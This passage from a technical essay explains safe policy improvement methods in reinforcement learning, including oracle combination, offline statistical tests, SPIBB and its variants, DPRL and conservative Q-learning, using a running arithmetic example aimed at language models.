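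The guarantee requires very small policy updates. With γ = 0.99, no action's probability may rise by more than about 1%, whereas PPO typically allows 20%. The slack, ζ, is also large. With γ = 0.9, D = 1.05, episodes of 20 steps, and ℓ_R and K·ℓ_P both equal to 0.001, ζ is about 1.2, while the largest possible return with rewards of at most 1 is just under 9.

Delgrange and colleagues also address a problem with compressed state representations. In one of their test mazes, two cells look equivalent under the current policy, but a certain move earns a large reward in one and a large penalty in the other. PPO learned to treat the cells as identical, so it always chose the safe move and earned about 4.8. Their algorithm, DeepSPI, distinguished between them and earned about 8.

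DeepSPI also did better than PPO overall on 57 Atari games. This is only indirect evidence for the theorem, because the algorithm removes the incentive to exceed the ratio limit but doesn't enforce the limit. A variant that learned its policy from simulated episodes, and so depended more on the world model, had a lower median score than the standard methods.

A model doesn't need such a simulator to generate plain text, but the same difficulty arises when it calls tools or talks to people, because it has to predict their responses.

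### Which teacher is better?

So far the source of a departure hasn't mattered. When a teacher suggests it, "the teacher is better" could mean three different things:

- The teacher has a higher expected return over all prompts.
- The teacher has a higher value from this state, if it writes the rest of the solution.
- The teacher's next action is better than the baseline's average action, if the baseline then writes the rest.

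These can all disagree. Here are three teachers for the student from the earlier sections, which solves 70% of products and 96% of sums. The first opens with 20² − 3², the second splits the product, and the third uses column multiplication.

| | Average over both tasks | Success on the product, working alone | Student's success after copying the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
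| Squares teacher | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Splitting teacher | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Column teacher | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.40 |

Each teacher beats the student in exactly one column. The squares teacher is excellent at products but solves only 60% of sums. The splitting teacher uses the right method but makes arithmetic errors. The column teacher is slightly better overall because it solves every sum.

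The right test of a teacher depends on how the student uses it. A developer who has to pick one model for every prompt should look at the average. If the system can hand the whole problem to a teacher, the second column matters. A student that borrows a single step and then continues by itself needs the third column, which appears in the safe-departure rule. By that test, the weakest of the three teachers gives the best advice. Methods that weight a teacher's actions by their advantage for the student, like that of Sabbaghi and colleagues, also use this test.

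The obvious drawback is that the student turns down the squares teacher's opening, although the student could reach 98% if it learned the whole method.

### Several outside policies

A learner with several outside policies can compare their values state by state. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal, 2020) studies this case. In this literature, an *oracle* is a policy the learner can consult, and it may perform poorly.

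The simplest scheme is *max-following*, which in each state takes the action of the policy with the highest value from that state. In an example by Cheng and colleagues, one policy always goes left, the other always goes right, and each earns a reward of ½. Switching between them once earns ¾, and switching twice earns 1.

The performance difference lemma shows why switching is safe. The cancellation in its proof works for any function of the state that is zero at the end of the episode, so we can replace V_b with the highest value among the K policies:

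$$f^{\max}(s)=\max_{k}V^k(s)$$

Suppose policy k has the highest value in the current state, so max-following takes k's action. Under k, the reward plus the value of the next state equals the value of the current state on average. In the next state, f^max is at least k's value, since it is the maximum of the K policies' values. So f^max plus the reward so far cannot fall on average at any step, and max-following earns on average at least as much as the best of the K policies from every state. If the baseline is one of the K policies, max-following is no worse than the baseline from any state.

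Max-following uses the second test, the value of following a teacher to the end. It is safe because the teacher remains available, so after the squares teacher's opening, the squares teacher can continue. A student that has to work alone is equally safe only if it can reproduce both the opening and the continuation.

If one oracle is best in every state, max-following copies it exactly and never improves on it, even when improving would be easy. *Max-aggregation* fixes this by looking one step ahead. It considers every possible action, including those that no oracle would take, and picks the one with the highest reward plus f^max in the next state. Max-following's action is among the options, so max-aggregation does at least as well by this measure. The same proof shows that it is never worse than the best oracle in any state.

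Neither method always beats the other. In another example from the same paper, max-aggregation compares two next states valued at 0.70 and 0.75, chooses the second, and ends with 0.75. Max-following chooses the first and reaches the best outcome by switching oracles later. Max-aggregation misses this outcome because f^max values each state as if a single oracle will finish the episode, so it undervalues states from which further switching would increase the reward. When some of the rewards are swapped, max-aggregation earns more than max-following.

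### When the oracles' values have to be learned

All of this assumes that the learner knows the values V^k. If each estimate is off by at most ε, the policy that looks best may be up to 2ε worse than the true best. This can happen at every decision, so max-following may lose up to 2εH. The learner can reduce the loss by deciding less often. If it chooses a policy only ten times per solution, the bound is 20ε, regardless of the number of tokens.

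Taking a maximum also favours lucky estimates. If ten oracles each succeed half the time and each is tested on ten attempts, the highest observed success rate will be about 0.74 on average.

Cheng and colleagues turn max-aggregation into a training algorithm called MAMBA. In each round, the learner starts an episode and at a random moment hands over to a randomly chosen oracle, which finishes it. The outcome helps to train an estimate of that oracle's value. The learner then runs a full episode of its own and updates its policy using advantages relative to the estimated f^max. After N rounds, the best policy so far satisfies, in expectation,

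$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[f^{\max}(s_0)\big]+\Delta-\epsilon_{\Pi}-O\big(\beta+\sqrt{\nu/N}\big)$$

The term Δ is the extra gain from looking one step ahead, and it is never negative. The term ε_Π measures how far the learner's class of policies is from being able to represent max-aggregation, which matters when a small student learns from large teachers. The variance ν of the updates matters less as training goes on, but the bias β does not go away with more rounds unless the value estimates improve. With estimated values, the guarantee therefore weakens from never doing worse than the best oracle to doing worse by at most an amount that depends on the bias, and the theorem gives no number for that amount.

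*Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles* (Hussing, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) gives a more explicit guarantee for max-following. Its algorithm builds the policy one step at a time. To choose each step, it runs the policy built so far and estimates every oracle's value on the states the policy reaches. The resulting policy comes close to the best single oracle, provided the estimates are very accurate. The permitted mean squared error shrinks with the fourth power of the episode length, so doubling the length divides it by sixteen.

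MAPS, introduced in *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles* (Liu, Yoneda and colleagues, 2023), tries to use the learner's attempts more efficiently by replacing MAMBA's random choice of oracle. It hands control to the oracle with the highest plausible value, meaning the estimate plus a margin for uncertainty. For K oracles and fixed gaps between them, finding the best one in a given state takes on the order of K + H² log K visits instead of KH² log K. The number of visits still grows with the inverse square of the gaps, so telling apart two oracles that differ by one point takes about a hundred times as many visits as telling apart two that differ by ten. MAPS beat MAMBA on three of four simulated control tasks. The exception was a walking robot, where the experimenters suspected that value estimates were inaccurate in the states the learner met early in training.

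*Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (Liu, Yoneda and colleagues, 2023) presents RPI, which adds the learner to the set of oracles. Where the learner is already the best of the set, it stops imitating and learns from its own rewards. RPI trains five value networks for each policy and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. If the value estimate for the oracle that appears best is too uncertain, RPI uses the learner's estimated value instead.

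The main experiment covered eight simulated control tasks, with three partly trained oracles for each task and five runs per method. RPI achieved the highest return on all eight, ahead of MAMBA, MAPS and ordinary PPO. When the task was to swing up and balance a pole on a cart, RPI reached a return of 645 with all three oracles and stayed below 600 with any one of them, so it combined their strengths. Accounting for uncertainty when choosing which policy should finish an episode improved results by 40% overall, compared with using the average estimates alone.

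These results show that combining weak policies can work well, but RPI's guarantee has the same kind of error term as MAMBA's. In *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case*, Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues argue that conservative policy iteration and its descendants have a similar gap, because their guarantees require accurate values for every action in every state. That seems too strong for Kakade and Langford's original algorithm, which checks each candidate with fresh episodes and needs accuracy only on average, but it is a fair criticism of methods that rely on a learned value network instead. Eshwar and colleagues compute a lower bound on the true value and guarantee improvement over that bound. The actual return can still fall, but not below the bound.

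RPI's oracle set includes the current learner but not the original baseline, so a developer who wants protection against falling below the baseline would have to add a frozen copy of it as another oracle. Even then, the protection is only as reliable as the learner's estimates of the baseline's value in states the baseline rarely visits.

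## Guarantees from a fixed dataset: tests and fallback rules

MAMBA, RPI and the other algorithms for combining policies improve their value estimates by running new episodes. A developer who has only a record of the baseline's past attempts can't do this, and has to decide whether to adopt a new policy before trying it. The developer can estimate the new policy's return from the record and adopt the policy only if it passes a statistical test. Alternatively, the developer can restrict the new policy in advance so that it copies the baseline wherever the record has little data.

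### Testing a candidate on old data

The algorithm of Thomas and colleagues works as follows:

1. Set aside a fifth of the recorded episodes for training and keep the rest for the test.
2. Use the training part to choose a single candidate policy.
3. Multiply the return of each test episode by its importance weight, which is the product of the importance ratios at every step.
4. Average the weighted returns and subtract a margin for sampling error. This gives a lower bound on the candidate's expected return that holds with probability 1 − δ.
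5. Adopt the candidate if the lower bound reaches the chosen floor, and otherwise keep the baseline.

For an episode with return R, the weighted return in step 3 is

$$X=R\,\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The revised student from the importance-ratio example splits the product in 80% of attempts, compared with 60% for the baseline. Its weighted returns average 0.80, as before, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the size of the margin depends on the number of returns.

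Thomas and colleagues offer three ways to calculate the margin. A *concentration inequality* is valid for any distribution of returns. It caps very large weighted returns, which can only lower the estimate, and subtracts a worst-case allowance for error. Student's t-test assumes the average is normally distributed, and a bootstrap estimates the spread by resampling the data 2,000 times. These two give tighter bounds but can exceed the stated error rate, so Thomas and colleagues call them "semi-safe".

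With δ = 0.05 and a sample that matches the true averages, the lower bounds in the example are:

| Test attempts | t-test | Concentration inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 400 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 800 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

If the floor is 0.70, the t-test accepts the candidate at 400 attempts and the concentration inequality accepts it at 800. The experiments show a similar difference. The bootstrap certified improvements with as few as 50 episodes. On Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, the concentration inequality needed 900 episodes, or 400 if the algorithm also kept the candidate close to the initial policy.

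If the floor is the initial policy's estimated return, it also has some error. For example, a baseline that succeeded in 700 of 1,000 recorded attempts could easily have a true success rate of 72%, so a candidate certified to reach 70% might be slightly worse than the baseline. A developer can allow for this by setting the floor at the top of the baseline's confidence interval.

Long episodes are a more serious problem, because the importance weight is a product over all steps. In the example, the average squared weight is 1.17 for one choice between the two openings. The average would be 4.7 for a solution with ten independent choices of the same kind, and about 2,200 for one with fifty. The variance of the estimate and the amount of data needed grow accordingly. Laroche and colleagues cite a proof that tests based on importance weights can need exponentially more data as episodes get longer.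 For language models, this approach therefore suits candidates that differ from the baseline at only a few tokens.

### One dataset, many tests

The guarantee covers one test of one candidate. Suppose a developer saves ten checkpoints from a training run, all with true success rates just below the floor, and tests each on the same 400 attempts with δ = 0.05. By the union bound, the chance that at least one passes by luck can be as high as 50%, and the developer would then adopt a checkpoint that is below the floor.

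This is why Thomas and colleagues pick one candidate before they look at the test data. Another standard remedy is to divide δ by the number of candidates. With ten candidates, the t-test in the example would need about 240 attempts instead of about 100. But this works only if the developer fixes the list of candidates in advance. A developer who adjusts the training after a failed test and retests on the same episodes has used the test data to choose the next candidate.

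Daedalus, an incremental version of the algorithm that keeps proposing new policies as data come in, has the same problem. One variant discards its test data after each accepted policy. Thomas and colleagues recommend a second variant, which keeps the data because larger test sets allow faster progress. But the old test data have influenced which policies the algorithm runs and hence which candidates it proposes, so the test is no longer independent. They argue that this bias is small compared with how conservative the concentration inequality is. That may well be right for a handful of updates, but strictly the guarantee holds only until the policy first changes.

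### Copying the baseline where data are thin

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (SPIBB), the method of Laroche and colleagues, puts the caution into the policy itself. Its unit of evidence is the state-action pair, meaning a particular action in a particular state. The algorithm counts how often each pair occurs in the record and compares the count with a threshold N∧:

1. Build a model of the environment from the record, with observed frequencies as transition probabilities and observed averages as rewards.
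2. Mark every pair with a count below N∧ as uncertain.
3. Give each uncertain action exactly the probability it has under the baseline.
4. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value.
5. Recalculate the values under the new policy and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

Here is a made-up record of 1,000 attempts at 17 × 23 with four openings. The threshold is N∧ = 50, so the last two openings are uncertain.

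| Opening | Baseline probability | Attempts | Estimated value | SPIBB | Relaxed SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the product | 0.58 | 580 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.995 |
| Column multiplication | 0.40 | 400 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 20² − 3² | 0.015 | 15 | 0.33 | 0.015 | 0 |
| 17 × 25 − 17 × 2 | 0.005 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Ordinary offline reinforcement learning would always choose the last opening, because all five recorded attempts succeeded. But five successes could be luck, and if the opening really works only 60% of the time, always choosing it would lower the student's success rate from 69% to 60%. SPIBB leaves the opening at its old probability and moves the 40% probability from column multiplication to splitting, which raises the estimated success rate from 69% to 89%.

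SPIBB also keeps the squares opening, which usually fails, just as it keeps any other bad habit that is rare in the record. The relaxed version in the last column can lower the probability of an uncertain action but never raise it. Laroche and colleagues could not prove a guarantee for this version, but it was even safer than the original in most of their experiments.

For the original version, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's return is no more than ζ below the baseline's, where

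$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\log\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}\;-\;\Big(J_{\hat M}(\pi)-J_{\hat M}(\pi_b)\Big)$$

The symbols are:

- V_max is the largest possible return in absolute value, and γ is the discount factor.
- |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.
- N∧ is the threshold and δ the failure probability.
- M̂ is the model built from the record, so the final bracket is the improvement that the model predicts.

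The first term limits how wrong the model can be about the two policies being compared. The factor 2^|S|, the number of subsets of states, appears because an action could lead to any state in the worst case, so the proof has to bound the error for every subset of possible next states. The predicted improvement reduces the slack ζ, and if it is large enough to make ζ negative, a real improvement is guaranteed.

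The proof works even when some state-action pairs have hardly any data. It groups a well-recorded action with any uncertain actions the policy copies from the baseline before its next free choice, and treats them as one long action. Because the baseline collected the data, the dataset contains fair samples of these whole sequences, even where individual steps are rare. An earlier bound by Petrik and colleagues depends on the least-recorded pair in the dataset, which made it useless in all of Laroche and colleagues' experiments. With SPIBB, the developer chooses the threshold N∧, and pairs below it no longer weaken the bound.

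### The theorem in a small gridworld

Laroche and colleagues' first test used a grid of 25 cells with four actions. An agent starts in one corner and receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the opposite corner. It moves in the intended direction 75% of the time and slips otherwise. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the baseline's return is 0.4 and the best policy's is 0.6.

Suppose we allow a slack of 0.1, half of the possible gain, with δ = 0.05. The logarithm in the theorem is 25.6, and V_max is 1. Without credit for predicted improvement, the threshold has to be

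$$N_\wedge=\frac{32\times 25.6}{0.1^2\times 0.05^2}\approx 33\text{ million}$$

SPIBB may therefore change an action's probability in a cell only after the agent has tried that action there about 33 million times. Even if the model predicted the full gain of 0.2, a guarantee with no slack would need about 8 million tries.

In the experiments, thresholds of 20 or less were enough. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets of each size, trained a policy on each, and averaged the results of the worst 1%. With N∧ = 20, SPIBB was safe by this measure and close to optimal on large datasets. It fell slightly below the baseline only with low thresholds and datasets of ten episodes. Ordinary offline learning improved average performance but sometimes produced terrible policies, even from large datasets, because it relied on actions that appeared in the data only once or twice.

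With N∧ = 20, the first term of the theorem is 128, while no return can exceed 1, so the theorem can't explain SPIBB's good results. Probably, a few dozen samples are enough to expose most bad actions in this kind of environment, and copying the baseline limits the damage from the rest. The results are useful evidence for the method, but a developer can't use them to calculate the probability of failure in a new environment.

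Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, reached a similar conclusion on a problem called Wet Chicken, in which a person in a boat tries to stay close to a waterfall without going over it. The problem has 25 river positions and five actions. The baseline scores 29.5 and they allowed a slack of 8, so the floor is 21.5, barely above the 20.7 earned by moving at random. For this weak guarantee they calculated a threshold of about 1.8 million (their formula gives nearly 2.1 million with δ = 0.05). SPIBB would have returned the baseline unchanged unless the record held well over ten million observations, so they left it out of the test.

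How much a fallback rule helps also depends on the quality of the baseline. Laroche and colleagues tested baselines of varying quality in randomly generated environments with 50 states. When the baseline was close to optimal, only the SPIBB algorithms were safe in the worst 1% of runs. When it was close to random, ordinary offline learning was safe and performed better, and SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets.

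They also replaced the counts with a measure of similarity between states, to use a neural network on a simulated helicopter task. Over 300 runs for each setting, ordinary deep reinforcement learning performed worse than the baseline on average, while SPIBB performed better. A language model would need a similar substitute. The record may contain a thousand attempts at the same prompt, but after a few dozen tokens nearly every partial solution is unique, so SPIBB with exact counts would copy the baseline almost everywhere.

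### A budget for uncertain changes

A hard threshold treats an action with 49 samples like one with none. Soft-SPIBB, the method of Nadjahi and colleagues, allows small changes to any action but makes uncertain ones expensive. In every state, the new policy must satisfy

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big|\ \le\ \varepsilon$$

where e(s, a) is an error bound that shrinks with the square root of the count, and ε is the budget. We can apply this to the four openings, treating the choice as a problem with one state. With δ = 0.05, the error is about 0.13 for splitting, 0.16 for column multiplication and 1.42 for the opening with five attempts. A budget of 0.1 could move 34 percentage points from column multiplication to splitting, or only 6 points to the barely tested opening. The practical algorithm repeatedly takes probability from the worst action and gives it to the one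 with the largest gain per unit of error.

This worked better than SPIBB in Nadjahi and colleagues' experiments, both on average and in the worst runs. In their random environments, it became slightly unsafe only with near-optimal baselines and fewer than 20 recorded episodes.

In *Evaluation of Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, Scholl (2021) first described a gap in the proof of safety. Nadjahi and colleagues' bound of εV_max/(1 − γ) applies only if the model's estimate of the new policy's average advantage over the baseline is at least zero in every state. The algorithm satisfies this condition if it stops after one round of improvement. The full version runs many rounds and may violate it, because later rounds compare actions by their value under the latest policy, not the baseline.

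Nadjahi and colleagues proved a second theorem for the full version, but it needs an extra assumption. Roughly, the uncertainty about the next state-action pair must on average be less than 1/γ times the uncertainty about the current one. Scholl and colleagues show that this fails in very simple environments. For example, a state might have one action that leads to four other states with equal probability. If the record contains 100 visits to the first state, it contains about 25 to each of the others, so the uncertainty about them is twice as large. With γ = 0.95, the assumption allows an increase of only about 5%. Even with two equally likely next states, the assumption fails whenever γ is above 0.71.

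The assumption also fails outside contrived examples. Scholl and colleagues searched the random environments from the original experiments and, for discount factors above 0.6, found no baseline and dataset that satisfied it everywhere. It would fail for a language model at any token where the model is undecided, because the recorded solutions split there and each branch has less data.

Their repair adds the missing condition to the algorithm by requiring the new policy to have a non-negative average advantage in every state, with values estimated from the returns observed after each action in the record. Using observed returns also fixes a second flaw. The original proof applied a bound for averages of independent samples to values calculated from a model, which are not such averages. The corrected theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that no state's value falls by more than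 εG_max/(1 − γ), where G_max is the largest possible return of a single episode. It requires the returns used for each estimate to be independent of one another.

The repaired algorithm performed almost as well as the original. But the settings that worked best for both had δ = 1, which permits failure every time, and on the random environments ε = 2, which permits a loss of 40 times the largest return. Scholl and colleagues therefore ran a separate test on Wet Chicken with settings that gave a meaningful guarantee. They used the floor of 21.5 again and looked at the worst 1% of 10,000 runs:

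| Recorded steps | Repaired Soft-SPIBB | With a tighter error bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 |

The tighter error bound accounts for how much the returns vary. With 10,000 steps, neither version improved noticeably on the baseline's 29.5. Even with a million steps, both scored well below the best policy's 43.1. No run fell below the floor, which suggests that the bounds are still much looser than necessary.

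### When the baseline's probabilities are unknown

SPIBB copies the baseline's probabilities, so the developer has to know them. That is easy if the baseline is the developer's own model. If the record comes from human experts, or from a commercial model that returns only text, the developer has to estimate the probabilities from the record.

Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, prove that a guarantee survives this step with more slack. If the estimate uses observed frequencies from N episodes, the slack grows by

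$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|S||A|+4\log(1/\delta')}{2N}}$$

and the failure probability by 2δ′, where R_max is the largest one-step reward. For the gridworld with 1,000 episodes and δ′ = 0.025, the extra slack is about 16, so this bound is also far too loose to use. No choice of N∧ or ε can reduce it. Simão and colleagues explain that it has to be this way, since otherwise one could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and claim a guaranteed improvement over that policy.

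In practice the loss was much smaller. They generated 1,000 datasets of each size for the helicopter task and trained a neural network to imitate the baseline from each. The table gives the share of runs in which the final policy beat the true baseline's average score:

| Method | 3,000 recorded steps | 10,000 recorded steps |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| Ordinary deep reinforcement learning | 0.1% | 7.6% |
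| SPIBB, true baseline | 92.8% | 99.2% |
| SPIBB, estimated baseline | 58.2% | 97.3% |
| Soft-SPIBB, true baseline | 99.0% | 100% |
| Soft-SPIBB, estimated baseline | 76.0% | 99.6% |

The estimated baseline was almost always worse than the true baseline it imitated. With 10,000 steps, SPIBB's improvements elsewhere nearly always made up for this. With 3,000 steps, SPIBB with an estimated baseline beat the true baseline only slightly more than half the time.

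### Fewer samples for the same guarantee

Part of SPIBB's enormous data requirement comes from the factor 2^|S|. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes this factor by rewriting the environment in the proof, without changing the algorithm. An action that can lead to many states becomes a chain of steps, each of which either moves the agent to one particular state or continues along the chain. Every policy's return stays the same, but each step has only two outcomes, whose probabilities are much easier to estimate.

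The threshold then grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of the number itself. In the gridworld, this cuts the requirement roughly in half. With 1,000 states and the same slack, the requirement would fall from about 900 million visits to fewer than 30 million. But the factor 1/(ζ²(1 − γ)²) remains, so the requirement is still far beyond most datasets.

Decision Points RL (DPRL), which Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, introduced, makes fewer changes to the baseline. It changes the policy only in states where some action meets two conditions:

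- The record contains the action at least N∧ times in that state.
- The action's estimated value is at least the baseline's average value there.

These states are the *decision points*. In each one, the new policy picks the best action that meets both conditions. In all other states, it returns "defer" and the baseline acts, so the developer doesn't need to know the baseline's probabilities, but the baseline has to remain available after training.

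With the four openings and N∧ = 50, only splitting qualifies, so DPRL would always split the product. Unlike SPIBB, it drops the two rare openings. This is safe because the baseline's average of 69% already includes whatever those openings contribute, and splitting beats that average.

The guarantee has the same form as before. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

$$\zeta=\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N_\wedge}\log\frac{C(N_\wedge)}{\delta}}$$

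where C(N∧) is the number of state-action pairs that reach the threshold. States the baseline rarely visits don't enter the formula at all. For the gridworld with a slack of 0.1, δ = 0.05 and no credit for predicted improvement, the methods compare as follows:

| Rule | Visits needed per state-action pair |
|---|---|
| SPIBB | 33 million |
| SPIBB with Wienhöft and colleagues' bound | about 17 million |
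| Repaired Soft-SPIBB, to switch fully from one action to another | 2.7 million |
| DPRL, if all 100 pairs reach the threshold | 300,000 |

The last two need less data partly because they estimate only the baseline's values, directly from observed returns, instead of modeling every transition. Most of the remaining 300,000 comes from the factor 1/(1 − γ), which allows for an error at every step of a long episode.

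If the student departs from the baseline only once, the requirement is modest. In the record of 1,000 attempts, splitting has an estimated advantage of 0.90 − 0.69 = 0.21. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, the true advantage is at least 0.10 with 95% confidence, after allowing for the choice between the two well-recorded openings. By the performance difference lemma, a student that always splits and otherwise continues like the baseline then gains at least ten percentage points on this product. Guarantees from a fixed record can therefore be useful for a few well-tested decisions, but not for a complete rewrite of the policy.

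DPRL also works well for actions that can lead to many different states. In one of Sharma and colleagues' examples, a good action leads into a "forest" of states that each appear only a few times in the record. Methods that lower the estimated value of rarely seen states reject the action, even though it appears often in the record and usually ends well. This situation arises constantly with language models. The 580 solutions that start by splitting may all continue in different words, but together they give a reliable estimate of how well splitting works.

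Sharma and colleagues tested DPRL on a 10 × 10 gridworld with a "careless expert", which acts optimally except in a few states, where it picks the worst action 90% of the time. DPRL improved on this expert even in the worst 5% of runs, and its average return matched that of competing methods. The researchers also applied DPRL to intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. With N∧ = 50, it deferred to the clinicians more than 95% of the time, so a doctor could realistically review the few changes it proposed. It was also the only method with an estimated outcome better than the clinicians'. That estimate comes from old records rather than from treating patients, so it is much weaker evidence than the gridworld results.

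### An outside model's confidence is not data

None of these guarantees depends on how a change was proposed. Thomas and colleagues allow any learning method to propose the candidate, so it could be a student trained with a teacher. The test still uses only the baseline's recorded attempts. If the student has learned an opening that the baseline never uses, no recorded attempt includes it, so it adds zero to the estimated return. When returns can't be negative, this makes the estimate too low, so the test may reject a good student but doesn't become more likely to accept a bad one.

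A developer with ten specialist teachers could train one student with each and test all ten students. This has the same problem as testing ten checkpoints, because it still takes ten tests, whatever the teachers' reputations.

The teacher's probability for an action cannot replace the count in a fallback rule. Suppose a teacher gives the squares opening a probability of 0.99. The record still contains 15 attempts, five of them successful, so SPIBB keeps the opening at 1.5% and DPRL ignores it. The high probability may be based on a great deal of experience, but only of how the teacher itself does after this opening.

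Adding the teacher's solutions to the record can be worse than leaving them out. Suppose the teacher contributes 1,000 solutions that start with the squares opening, and 980 are correct. If the rule scores each opening by its average outcome, the squares opening now has 1,015 attempts and an estimated value of 0.97, so SPIBB would move nearly all the probability to it. But this student succeeds only 30% of the time when it continues from that opening, so its success rate would drop from 69% to about 30%. The opening has enough attempts to meet SPIBB's threshold, but most of those attempts are the teacher's, and SPIBB's proof requires the baseline to have collected the data.

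The teacher can still help decide which data to collect. The developer can take the opening of a solution from the teacher, have the baseline finish it 200 times, and check the answers. These attempts do count, because they measure how often the baseline succeeds from that opening. If 60 succeed, the true success rate is below 39% with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality, and the developer can reject the suggestion. This requires fresh attempts and a verifier, so the developer is no longer working from a fixed dataset.

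## Pessimistic value estimates in offline reinforcement learning

Rules that count recorded attempts are of little use for long texts. A neural network can still estimate the value of an unrecorded action by generalising from similar recorded ones. Some of these estimates will be far too high, and a learner that picks the action with the highest estimate will often pick an overestimated one. *Pessimistic* methods counter this by assigning each policy the lowest value consistent with the data.

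### Picking the highest estimate

Taking a maximum favours estimates that are too high by chance, as with the ten equally good oracles earlier, and the effect grows with the number of options. Suppose every opening leads to a correct answer 70% of the time, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard error of ten percentage points. The highest of five estimates will then average about 82%, and the highest of a hundred about 95%.

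That mistake is harmless because the openings are equally good, but it does harm when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose one opening succeeds 70% of the time and the record contains thousands of attempts at it, so its estimate is almost exact. Four rare openings each succeed 60% of the time, and their estimates have a standard error of 15 percentage points. In about 69% of datasets, at least one rare opening looks better than the good one, and a learner that switches to it lowers its success rate by ten percentage points.

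If the learner subtracts two standard errors from every estimate before comparing them, the good opening's value stays at 0.70, and a rare opening needs an estimate of 1.00 to match it. The learner then makes the wrong choice in only about 1.5% of datasets.

The problem gets worse over many steps. Algorithms usually estimate an action's value as the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the next state's value depends on what the new policy would do there, while the record contains only what the old policy did. An overestimate at one step therefore feeds into the step before it, and an offline algorithm cannot discover the error by trying the action. If every step overestimates by a further 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the estimate at the start can be too high by about 5.

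### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method of Kumar and colleagues, changes how the value estimates Q are trained. Ordinary training reduces the squared difference between Q(s, a) and its target, the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. CQL adds a penalty, averaged over the recorded states:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi_b}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

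Here π is the new policy, π̂_b is the frequency of each action in the record, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Minimising the penalty lowers the values of actions the new policy favours and raises the values of actions in the record. If an action is common in the record, the squared error counteracts the penalty as soon as Q moves away from its target. A rare action contributes few examples to the squared error, so the penalty lowers its value a long way.

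When Q is a table with a separate entry for every state and action, setting the derivative to zero gives the exact result of an update:

$$Q(s,a)=\text{target}-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_b(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

An action's value estimate falls by 199α if the new policy takes the action 200 times as often as the old one, and stays the same if both take it equally often. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the average reduction over the new policy's actions is α times the chi-squared divergence between the policies, another measure of how far apart they are.

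The four openings from the record of 1,000 attempts show the effect of α. Their estimated success rates were 0.90, 0.40, 0.33 and 1.00, the last from only five attempts. The policies with the highest penalised value are:

| | Split the product | Column multiplication | 20² − 3² | 17 × 25 − 17 × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| α = 0.001 | 0.74 | 0 | 0 | 0.26 |
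| α = 0.01 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| α = 0.1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| α = 1 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.012 | 0.006 |

A very small α leaves a quarter of the probability on the barely tested opening, while a large α keeps the student so close to the baseline that it retains the baseline's bad habits. The penalty depends on each action's share of the record, not on how many times the action was tried, so a record ten times as large with the same proportions would give the same table. The developer has to lower α to benefit from the extra data.

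Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, CQL's estimate of the new policy's value is no higher than the true value in every recorded state. This guarantee covers only the average over the policy's actions, so the values of individual actions that are common in the record may still be too high. In their tests on three benchmark tasks, CQL predicted lower returns than the policy actually achieved, while the other methods tended to overestimate.

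A separate theorem covers safe improvement. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's return is no more than ζ below that of π̂_b, where

$$\zeta=2\left(\frac{C_r}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma R_{\max}C_T}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\mathbb{E}_s\left[\sqrt{\frac{|A|\,(D(s)+1)}{n(s)}}\right]-\Big(J_{\hat M}(\pi)-J_{\hat M}(\hat\pi_b)\Big)$$

D(s) is the chi-squared divergence in state s, n(s) is the number of recorded visits to s, and the average is over the states the new policy visits in M̂, the model built from the record. C_r and C_T are constants for the sampling error in rewards and transitions. As in SPIBB's theorem, the final bracket is the improvement the model predicts.

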